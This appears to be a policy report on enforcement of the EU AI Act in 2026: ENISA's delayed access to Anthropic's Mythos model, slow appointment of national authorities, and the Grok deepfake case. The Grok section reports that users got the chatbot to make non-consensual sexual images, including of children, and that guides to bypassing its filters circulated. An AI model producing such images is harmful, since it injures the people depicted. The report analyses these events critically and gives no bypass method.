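By then the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times. In late May it sent officials to San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had agreed within days to let ENISA join Project Glasswing.

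The two sides still had to agree on the terms. A source told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the discussions now concerned how to guarantee "secure access" on the European side. According to heise online, the two sides had also not settled how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European bodies used its model. A cybersecurity agency would want to know this before using an American company's software to search its own networks for weaknesses.

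In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models on national security grounds. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview, while the order shut ENISA out. Anthropic had to switch off both Mythos 5, the newer version, and Fable 5, a more restricted version of the same model, worldwide. The order ended on 30 June, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Fable 5 then returned to general use, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations.

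ENISA was still waiting for access when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The delay was three months from the model's release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), and five months from Anthropic's first announcement in April. ENISA may use the model only for defence, and it did not receive the latest version, Mythos 5.1. The UK institute had not received that version either, according to a source cited by Techzine.

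National agencies in the EU seem to have had no more success in getting access to Mythos. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) called the June offer to ENISA the first expansion of access outside the United States and the United Kingdom. If so, no member state's cybersecurity agency had the model in the first two months, when the early users were already repairing their software. There is no public sign that any of these agencies obtained it later that summer.

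### What compulsory powers could have changed

Without enforcement powers, the Commission could not impose a deadline or threaten a fine, so Anthropic could decide when to negotiate, which EU body to admit and on what terms. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American company for a place in its programme (CEPS, 2026). CEPS wanted the AI Office to be able to evaluate a model's hacking abilities itself, without relying on what the developer chose to report.

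But a lack of legal force cannot be the whole explanation, because the UK AI Security Institute had no compulsory powers over Anthropic either, and it tested Mythos months before ENISA did. In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026), Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks. Law called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with an institute with a proven record. This is plausible, and it makes the Office's slow recruitment look more damaging. The institute had spent its first years building a team that developers wanted to test their models, while the Office was still filling senior posts.

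It is also uncertain whether the Commission could have used its powers on Mythos had it held them in April. Anthropic had given the preview mainly to American organisations, so it could have argued that it had not yet placed the model on the EU market, the step that triggers most duties. Sioli herself spoke of what Anthropic should do if and when it released Mythos to the public. The Act's reach is least clear for models that are too dangerous for general release, which a supervisor would particularly like to examine.

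If the Commission had demanded access in mid-June, the American order would have forced Anthropic to choose between disobeying its own government and risking a European fine. The Commission could have fined the company or restricted its models in the EU, but neither would have given it access to Mythos. Schaefer reported in May that the US government already opposed wider access, so American policy may have slowed the talks well before the formal order.

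It is hard to say how much Europe lost by the delay. At the May hearing, Hans de Vries of ENISA said that advanced AI was not "security's doomsday" and pointed out that companies were already repairing flaws with less sophisticated models. This is a fair point about everyday security, but it is less reassuring about the flaws that only Mythos could find, which ENISA had no way of counting.

Cooperation worked when a developer was willing. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that OpenAI had given ENISA access to GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, ENISA had Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The new enforcement powers may have encouraged both companies, but the Commission has not said whether they or the political pressure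 influenced Anthropic's decision to share Mythos 5. Both companies gave access to ENISA, which can look for software flaws but cannot decide whether a provider has broken the AI Act.

The Commission also needs somewhere safe to run such models, whether it obtains them by agreement or by order. It is working with ENISA on a blueprint for access to advanced models. The blueprint includes a secure testing platform, which they are building with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Techzine reported in September that the platform should be ready by the end of 2026.

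## August 2025 to late 2026: the slow appointment of national authorities

Article 70 of the AI Act gave each member state until 2 August 2025, the day the duties of model providers took effect, to appoint at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority and to name a single point of contact. Most governments missed the deadline, and some still had no authority a year later.

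### What governments had to send to Brussels

Five weeks before the deadline, Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, wrote to the member states' representatives in Brussels. His letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, asked each government for a list of its authorities and what each would supervise, a report on whether they had enough money and staff, and the national rules on penalties. The Act sets maximum fines but leaves each state to write the rules for imposing them, so a government can name an authority that has no power to fine anyone.

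By default, the authority that already checks a type of product also checks the AI inside it, and financial supervisors check the AI that banks use. A government that prefers another arrangement must justify it and explain how the bodies will coordinate. For high-risk systems used by police, border officials and courts, the supervisor must be the data protection authority or an equally independent body. But most countries had no product regulator that was an obvious choice to supervise hiring tools, exam scoring or the labelling of deepfakes, so ministries had to agree on who would do it.

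Viola also asked any government without a law in place to give an expected date and mention political events that might delay it. In *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, Pinto (2025) surveyed the preparations up to 23 July 2025 and found that 21 of the 27 governments had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Thirteen had not announced which authorities they would choose. Only Denmark and Lithuania had formally appointed theirs by the deadline.

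Pinto gives several reasons for the delays. French officials spent months arguing over which regulator would get which powers. Luxembourg's government had introduced its bill in good time, but parliament was still examining it. Germany held early elections in 2025, and outgoing governments tend to leave such decisions to their successors. Austria had still appointed nobody at the end of July 2026, and the opposition Green party (Grüne, 2026) blamed a year of quarrels over responsibility. These reasons have little to do with AI, since any law that depends on 27 separate political decisions will run into an election or a dispute over powers somewhere.

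### Why the counts disagree

According to Marcelin, the European Commission's public list included single points of contact for eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. An April copy of the list marks three of the eight, those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, keeps a more detailed record based on national laws and announcements. On 17 June 2026, it counted nine states that had appointed both kinds of authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve more were partly ready, with a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

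The two lists only partly overlap. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta were on the institute's list of nine but not on the Commission's, while Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain were on the Commission's list but only partly ready by the institute's standard. The Commission lists contact points that governments have notified, and examining the notifications takes time. The institute looks for a legal act appointing the authorities.

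The latest count, from 1 September 2026, is much higher because it covers individual bodies, and one country can add a dozen to the total. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) describes a database of 72 bodies with duties under the Act, 41 of them market surveillance authorities, across the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Some entries are only a government's likely choice. The database includes Belgium's telecoms regulator, for example, although in June its role still rested on a coalition agreement. The database also leaves bodies out, since the Irish, French and Dutch plans alone name 42 market surveillance authorities.

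The June figures therefore remain the best guide to how many states were ready, although they were already going out of date. The lower house of Poland's parliament had passed its AI bill six days earlier.

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a much larger number and also reports that all member states met the deadline. CMS counted the national bodies, including Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira, that enforce EU product law in 38 categories. Under the default rule, some of these bodies do become AI supervisors for their own products. But the categories include tobacco and crystal glass, which are not in Annex I of the AI Act, so 2,000 is too high even as a count of these default supervisors. Every member state had product inspectors before the AI Act, and having them does not mean that anyone is responsible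 for supervising hiring tools.

By June 2026, all 27 member states had named the authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities. CMS counts 208 of them. The claim that every state has designated its authorities is true of these bodies, but they do not enforce the AI Act itself. They can ask for documents about high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III. Since the July 2026 amendment, they must send requests under the Act to the market surveillance authority, so this power is of little use in a country that has not appointed one. They can still ask companies directly where other laws allow it.

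Even the institute's count of nine may be too high. Denmark was one of the two states that met the deadline, yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August 2026 that the Danish government was still choosing the authorities to supervise the new transparency rules. A bill to settle the matter had lapsed when the country held an election in March. Most likely, Denmark's 2025 law covered the parts of the Act that applied at the time, chiefly the bans, and the lapsed bill would have covered the rest.

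The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, Johan Busse, told the newspaper that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The Confederation of Danish Industry was also unhappy, because the government had postponed its bill until the next parliamentary year while companies still had to comply from 2 August and had no authority they could ask for guidance.

### Five national designs

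Under the Act, governments can appoint one AI regulator or several. Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner. Most larger countries involve several bodies, but differ in which one leads and how much of the work it does itself. The table shows the arrangements in June 2026, based mostly on the Future of Life Institute's record.

| | Lead authority | Other market surveillance authorities | Legal position |
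|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Traficom, the transport and communications agency | Existing regulators, including those for energy and medicines | Law in force since January 2026 |
| Ireland | Enterprise minister, until a National AI Office takes over | 15 existing bodies | Appointed in September 2025 |
| Spain | AESIA, an agency created for AI | Sectoral authorities | Agency created in 2023; law still in draft |
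| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Existing regulators in some sectors | Bill awaiting parliament's approval |
| France | Consumer protection and competition directorate | 17 authorities in the plan as a whole | Bill not yet passed |

Finland was five months late but still ahead of most of the EU. Its law mainly gave new powers to existing inspectors, so a company that makes medical devices deals with a medicines agency it already knows. Four bodies, two of them ministries, share the job of notifying authority. France also relied on existing regulators but was among the slower states, so this approach is not necessarily faster.

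The French plan is the most elaborate of the five. According to Pinto, up to three of the 17 authorities can share responsibility for the same kind of system. The data protection authority, CNIL, would supervise 15 areas of use. Pinto finds this hard to reconcile with the EU's attempts to simplify its digital laws. Start-ups would probably also struggle to work out which authority to contact.

Ireland tried to solve this problem with a central office. Matheson's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model for AI Oversight* dates the announcement to 16 September 2025 and counts the country among the first six to appoint its authorities. The National AI Office was due to open by 2 August 2026, coordinate the 15 bodies and replace the enterprise minister as single point of contact. The change would also make the contact point more independent, since the minister's job includes attracting technology companies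 to Ireland. Hungary has also made a minister its single point of contact.

Spain began earliest but had still not finished appointing its authorities in June 2026. It created its AI agency in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act. According to CMS, the draft law would have the agency supervise most of the bans, the transparency duties and five of the eight areas in Annex III, including education and hiring. The agency can recruit staff and write guidance in the meantime, but until the law passes, its enforcement powers are incomplete and Spain has no notifying authority.

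Germany chose a large existing regulator, the Federal Network Agency, which already oversees telecoms, energy, post and railways. On 10 February 2026, six months after the deadline, the cabinet adopted a bill that would make the agency both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority.

The German plan caused a dispute because it left out the data protection authorities, which had expected a role. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together at EU level, had recommended in 2024 that governments choose them to supervise high-risk systems because they are independent and have relevant legal and technical staff. An early German draft cited their focus on fundamental rights as a reason to exclude them, because the government wanted to remove supposed barriers to innovation. The German data protection authorities called the plan a "massive weakening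 of fundamental rights". They have an institutional interest in the outcome, but the draft suggests that the government wanted a supervisor that would be easier on companies. Pinto found that the Czech Republic, Italy, Lithuania and Poland had also excluded their data protection authorities.

It is hard to tell which design gives authorities the most capacity. Governments had to report their authorities' staff and money to the Commission, but the Future of Life Institute's record covers names and legal acts, not staff. A listed body may have a team of specialists or one official with other duties. Labels such as "centralised" are not much help either. Cabas Arráiz classes supervision as distributed in 20 of the 30 countries and centralised in eight, including the Netherlands, although the Dutch draft law of April 2026 divides the work among ten authorities.

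### No sign of infringement proceedings

When a member state fails to apply EU law, the Commission can send it a letter of formal notice and eventually take it to the Court of Justice. The Commission warned that it may do this to states that did not appoint an AI market surveillance authority on time. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have opened any such case.

The Commission has acted over a less prominent law, the Data Governance Act, which covers data sharing and has applied since September 2023. Agence Europe reported that the Commission sent letters of formal notice to 18 states for failing to appoint an authority under that act. Fourteen of them were also among the 18 states without a full set of AI authorities in June 2026. Each list contains two-thirds of the EU's members, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 12, and the actual overlap mostly reflects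 how common it is for states to miss this kind of deadline.

The Commission may have held back because its own position was weak. The technical standards and guidance that companies needed for the high-risk rules were also late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act. It would have been awkward to take 18 governments to court while asking them to approve that amendment. But because the Commission waited, governments have learned that they can miss the deadline without any visible penalty.

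### How the delay helped to postpone the high-risk rules

In recital 40 of the July 2026 amendment, the European Union's lawmakers wrote that "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities", together with late standards and guidance, threatened the start of the high-risk rules and could greatly increase companies' costs. They therefore moved the start for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for products under Annex I moved by a year, to 2 August 2028.

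In a country with no notifying authority, testing organisations cannot get approval under the AI Act to assess products such as surgical devices. The amendment temporarily allows bodies approved under existing product laws, such as the one on medical devices, to assess AI systems under certain conditions. This arrangement lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026 and ends in January 2028, six months before the rules for these products apply, so governments still need working notifying authorities by then.

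The delay in appointing authorities was probably not the decisive reason for the postponement. Companies use technical standards to show that they meet the requirements, and without those standards even 27 fully staffed authorities would have had trouble telling a company what to do. But the governments that had missed the deadline sat in the Council that approved the amendment, so they helped postpone rules they were not ready to enforce. The postponement then removed much of the pressure on them to get ready.

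The extra months also have a lasting effect, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin. The amendment clarifies that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system, the exemption covers all units of that type. A company that first sells a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 can keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Software changes often, so many products will eventually lose the exemption, but providers now have a reason to release early and to be careful about what they call a significant change.

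### What national authorities can enforce in the meantime

On 2 August 2026, the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). National enforcement can have begun only where an authority exists and has the necessary powers.

Those that do can act on the bans, such as the one on emotion recognition in workplaces, and on the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes. From 2 December 2026 they can also act on the new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. A breach of the transparency duties can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

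One transparency duty requires providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking. Companies that publish deepfakes got no extra time and had to label them from August.

The AI Office supervises some of the best-known chatbots, so national authorities cannot enforce these rules against every product. They supervise many smaller companies and most of the businesses and public bodies that use AI.

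No national fine or order under the Act appears to have become public by late November 2026. Some work is under way. According to Uuk, governments exchanged experience of market surveillance and the bans at the European AI Board's meeting on 18 November. The lack of public enforcement means little for the transparency rules, which had applied for less than four months. It means more for the bans, because most of them had applied since February 2025 and authorities could have penalised breaches from that August. Companies may be obeying the bans, but it is at least as likely that nobody was checking in much of the EU.

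Market surveillance authorities will have much more work when the rules for Annex III begin. Besides checking providers, they will receive reports from certain deployers, which must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

### Should national authorities do this work at all?

CMS makes the best case for dividing supervision among many regulators. AI is becoming part of every industry, so a central bank cannot supervise banks properly without looking at the AI they use to decide on loans. A separate AI authority would have to learn banking, medicine and lift safety. It would also duplicate inspections, because the medicines agency would still have to examine surgical devices. Pinto adds that existing authorities can draw on their experience, while a new body loses time organising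 itself but can build its teams around AI from the start.

National authorities also work in the local language. A rejected job applicant in Finland can complain to a Finnish authority in Finnish, and the authority's inspectors can read the hiring tool's instructions in the version the employer's staff use. An office in Brussels would be slow to notice a problem with a product sold in only one or two countries, and might never consider it important enough to investigate.

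The main objection is a long-standing one, that national authorities will interpret the same law differently. CMS itself expects this, at least in the first years, even though it thinks a single regulator is impossible. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. It concludes that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do. A company that sells the same hiring tool in ten countries could pass an inspection in one and have to redesign the tool in another.

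Many of these authorities may also lack the skills to use their powers. CMS doubts that most of them could understand an AI system's source code. Even the AI Office has struggled to hire technical staff, and a small country's consumer agency is unlikely to do better. Member states can call on the Act's Scientific Panel for help with difficult cases, and authorities can propose joint investigations with the Commission, but they still need staff who can recognise which cases are difficult.

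Some experts would go further and create a European digital agency to close the enforcement gap, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026). An agency would address the problem that some member states are readier than others, because it would need one founding law instead of 27. It would still need people who understand medical devices and banking, most of whom work for national regulators.

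So far, the evidence supports the worry about delay much more than the worry about conflicting interpretations, because national authorities have made hardly any public decisions that could conflict. The argument from sector knowledge has not been properly tested either. It is strongest for the high-risk rules, especially for regulated products, and those rules do not apply yet. The bans and transparency duties already in force apply across industries. A medicines agency has no special knowledge of deepfakes, so a single national or even European body could probably enforce the labelling rules just as well.

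## January to December 2026: Grok and its several supervisors

The AI Act is only one of the laws that apply to a chatbot in Europe, and the others have their own supervisors. In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of women and children. Authorities in Brussels, Dublin and Paris took up the case within weeks under three different laws, none of which was the AI Act.

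### What Grok produced

Users of X, Musk's social network, can call on Grok in their posts. In late 2025 and early 2026, a short text prompt was enough to make it undress a real person in a photograph, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Some of the people in the pictures were children. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* adds that users worked from ordinary photos posted online, and that the targets included celebrities and politicians.

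Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. This is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, so it indicates the rough scale, not an exact minimum.

xAI had few people working to prevent this. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, a year that ended with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. On 7 January, Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported that Grok was still producing such images. xAI announced technical restrictions later that month, but they did not end the problem. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relayed an investigation by the magazine Wired, which in June found dozens of sexual deepfakes on xAI's own site, Grok.com. Guides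 to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly.

### Investigations in Brussels, Dublin and Paris

| Law | Authority | Main question about Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | European Commission, with help from Ireland's media regulator | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok? |
| GDPR | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Did X have the right to process people's photos in this way? |
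| French criminal law | Paris prosecutor | Did the company or its managers commit offences? |
| AI Act, from 2 December 2026 | AI Office | Does Grok have adequate safeguards? |

The Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, under which X is a "very large online platform". *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies the basis of the case as Articles 34 and 35, which require such platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists the risks in question as illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a special risk report before adding Grok features that could greatly change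 those risks.

At the same time, the Commission extended its investigation of X, opened in December 2023, to cover the platform's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks child safety fears trigger DSA probe*. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is supporting the Grok investigation because X has its EU establishment in Ireland, as The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* explains.

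X looks vulnerable on risk assessment. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, and concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. X might still reply that Grok is a separate service.

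This question also affects the scope of the investigation. The Commission is looking at Grok's functions inside X, but the deepfakes that Wired found in June were on Grok.com. A decision against X might therefore not cover xAI's own website.

Data protection law applies to companies of any size and to a picture of a single person. A photo of someone identifiable is personal data, and a company needs a legal basis to alter it. In February 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, X's lead supervisor under the GDPR, opened an inquiry into X's Irish subsidiary over the Grok images.

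Prosecutors in Paris were already investigating X when the affair began, and they added the deepfakes to their inquiry. They searched the company's French offices on 3 February and summoned Musk to a voluntary interview in April. Vergnolle cites a March report in Le Monde that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. This was a suspicion, not a charge, but it shows that prosecutors can pursue individual managers under criminal law, while the Commission's case is against the company.

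### Why nobody used the AI Act

None of the AI Act's bans in force in January 2026 covered what Grok was doing. The closest one concerns AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, and Grok had not manipulated its victims into any decision. The duty to label deepfakes did not apply until August, and a label would have done little to help the women pictured.

The duties of model providers already applied by then, so the AI Office could have raised the images with xAI in a compliance dialogue. But it could not fine xAI or restrict the model until August.

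The AI Office would also have been the natural supervisor of the chatbot, since xAI had built both the chatbot and the model behind it. But its powers over such systems also began in August. Its competence over Grok inside X was less certain, because the 2024 text required the model and the system to come from "the same provider", and X's Irish subsidiary and xAI were different companies. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) describes Grok as the work of "the provider of X", which treats the two companies as one, though either could have disputed that. The July 2026 amendment settled the matter by making the AI Office solely competent for AI systems inside very large platforms.

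### The two new bans

Parliament and the Council added a ban on sexual deepfakes during the negotiations on the amendment. The Commission's proposal had not included one. The Commission counts the addition as the Act's ninth prohibited practice, but the text contains two separate bans.

One ban, which protects both adults and children, covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. European Union lawmakers explicitly included wholly synthetic material, so the child need not exist. There is an exception for people with a legal right to produce such material, such as police investigators or testers checking whether a system complies.

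The ban on non-consensual images excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies and realistic pictures in which the intimate parts remain covered. Many users had asked Grok to put women in bikinis, so the ban would not prohibit some of the images that caused the outcry, although data protection or criminal law might apply. The ban also excludes changing the background of an existing nude picture, because this does not expose the person any further.

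A provider breaks the law in either of two cases:

- The system's intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material. Most "nudification" apps, which exist to undress people in photos, belong here.
- The system has other purposes, but the prohibited material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

Grok would most likely fall under the second case. A provider is not liable for one freak result, because the outcome must be reproducible. It is also not liable if users get the images only after a significant technical modification, such as retraining an open model. But rewording a prompt to get past a filter is not a technical modification, and providers have to expect it.

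Deployers are liable only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Only professional users count as deployers, so the ban does not cover a teenager who uses an app to digitally undress a classmate. National criminal law has to deal with such cases.

### What counts as a reasonable and adequate safeguard

The amendment's examples of safeguards include removing sexual material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting how people use the system, and setting up a way to report abuse. A provider does not have to adopt all of them, since the measures must be reasonable for the particular system. For example, a company that runs its model through its own website can watch for misuse, while one that has released a model for download can do much less once people have copied it.

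Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. xAI's competitors therefore help set the standard for xAI. If other image generators refuse a request that Grok accepts, xAI will struggle to argue that nothing more was possible. Vergnolle cites a legal complaint that already accuses the company of lacking "industry-standard guardrails". But a weakness that all the leading products share might pass as the state of the art.

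The text is less clear on how well a safeguard has to work. The binding article requires it to "reliably prevent" the prohibited material, but the explanatory recital also allows measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 attempts greatly reduces the likelihood, but on a service with tens of millions of users it could still let through thousands of pictures.

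Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them. Authorities may find this half of the test more useful, because it may be hard to prove that a filter was inadequate on the day a company released it. It is easier to show that a guide to bypassing the filter had been public for months and that the company had done nothing about it.

Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, so the AI Office cannot use them to punish xAI for the pictures from January. It would have to show that Grok's safeguards were still inadequate after that date. Breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

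### Coordination and double punishment

If Grok still generates such images inside X, they could now lead to cases under the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR. The amendment deals with this overlap mainly in recital 32. For an AI system inside a very large platform, the "first point of entry" is the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, together with its measures to reduce the risks and its independent audit. The Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act may ask the AI Office for its opinion, including on whether one of the AI Act's bans applies. The AI Office can still investigate breaches afterwards.

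This order makes sense if the platform's report is complete. X did not mention Grok in its reports, so anyone who started with them would have found nothing on Grok to examine.

Under Recital 32, the two teams also need the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other. The AI Office may therefore have to ask for documents that colleagues elsewhere in the Commission already hold. The rule protects companies that answer a question for one purpose and do not expect the answer to be used for another, but it also slows the coordination that was a main reason for putting the Commission in charge of enforcing both laws.

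The principle of *ne bis in idem*, which forbids punishing someone twice for the same offence, also protects companies. Under the recital, authorities must take account of any final fine already imposed on the same provider for the same conduct, including under national law, so that the total stays proportionate. A fine from the Irish data protection authority would count. But in its *bpost* judgment of 2022, the EU's Court of Justice accepted two proceedings over the same facts if the laws pursue different aims, the authorities coordinate and the combined penalty is proportionate.

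X could argue that every case concerns the same images. The Commission could answer that failing to assess a risk is different from supplying a chatbot without safeguards, and that the two breaches took place at different times. That answer is fairly strong for the January images, but weaker for any that Grok produced after 2 December. Criminal prosecutions can also go ahead alongside the AI Act, but a member state that attaches criminal penalties to the new bans must make sure its courts do not punish the same conduct twice.

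### The cases in December 2026

The Commission had still not decided the Grok case on 3 December, more than ten months after opening it. This is not unusually slow, since the Commission took two years to fine X €120 million in a separate case, decided in December 2025, about matters such as the platform's blue ticks. dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026) reported in July that X's planned changes had satisfied the Commission for the time being. The Digital Services Act allows interim orders in urgent cases, but the Commission does not appear to have issued one over Grok. Vergnolle points to intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the law.

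The affair has had a financial cost even without a decision. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had taken over xAI by the time it prepared to go public. Clubic reports that SpaceX, in its filing, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at over €460 million.

When the new bans took effect, the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The Commission sent them under the Digital Services Act, which covers the app stores and search engines through which people find the apps, whereas the AI Act's bans apply to the companies that make or use them. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the bans, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply before they had its final interpretation.

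Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still accessible on the afternoon of 2 December, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament and reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received over six million visits from the EU in October. One afternoon is too short to judge a ban, but authorities had known since July when it would take effect and could have prepared their first cases.

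Responsibility for these sites is more scattered than for Grok because national authorities, some of which do not exist yet, supervise small operators that build on someone else's model. The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's lead authority, and Brussels supervises the chatbots that Google and Meta build on their own models. NewsIreland.EU nevertheless expects Ireland's new AI Office to be at the forefront because both companies have their European headquarters there.

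Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only better enforcement of existing rules. Doubt about the need for a ban is justified for Grok inside X, since the Commission already had a suitable law and has not finished using it. The case for a ban is much stronger for small sites. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found sites linking 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. The link was often indirect, such as a page placing a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait, but eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online.

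Shultz and colleagues argue that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU, while the Digital Services Act imposes its strongest duties only on the largest platforms. The new ban covers small sites too, but an authority cannot easily collect a fine from an anonymous operator abroad. Shultz and colleagues therefore want legal duties for the payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars that keep such sites running. They also want search engines to remove every result for a site once authorities have seized it.

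## July 2026: the amendment that moved more AI systems to the AI Office

The amendment that introduced the two bans also changed who supervises AI systems. The 2024 text gave the AI Office powers over products that a company builds on its own model, but it did not clearly exclude national authorities. The new text makes the Office solely responsible for most of these products and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It also returns some systems to the member states in a few fields, such as medical devices, but the Office gained work overall.

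### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, would have given the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems. The first was systems that a provider builds on its own model, except those related to the regulated products in Annex I. The second was systems that are, or are part of, a "very large" platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

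The Commission argued that companies would have to deal with only one regulator and that conflicting national decisions would become less likely. The Office was going to evaluate the models inside many of these systems anyway and could use the same expertise on the systems themselves. The Commission added that member states were struggling to find specialised staff and could concentrate on the systems left to them.

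These arguments are strongest for a developer's own chatbot, which is hard to examine separately from its model. They are weaker for AI systems inside platforms, which may not contain a general-purpose model if, for example, they only rank posts or select advertisements. For these systems, the better argument is that the Commission already supervises the same platforms under the Digital Services Act.

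The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called its amendments technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing. That reasoning is hard to accept for the transfer of supervision, which had obvious alternatives, such as joint supervision or a lead national authority for each company.

The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff. It planned to reassign 15 people and hire 38. The new hires would probably fill the 38 posts that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget in summer 2026. If so, those posts will do little to strengthen the supervision of models, because the Commission requested them for the extra work on systems.

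### Who wanted limits

The EU's data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), responded first, with a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked lawmakers to define the AI Office's role clearly in the binding articles. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation* explains that they did not want the Office's role to overlap with the EDPS's independent supervision of the AI that EU institutions develop or use. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, so an overlap could have let the Commission supervise its own AI tools.

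Lawmakers put this exclusion in recital 31 but not in Article 75, so the two authorities got what they wanted in a weaker form. The difference will rarely matter, because an EU institution that uses a chatbot from OpenAI or Mistral is an outside deployer, which the Office does not supervise anyway. A conflict is likely only if an institution builds a system on its own model.

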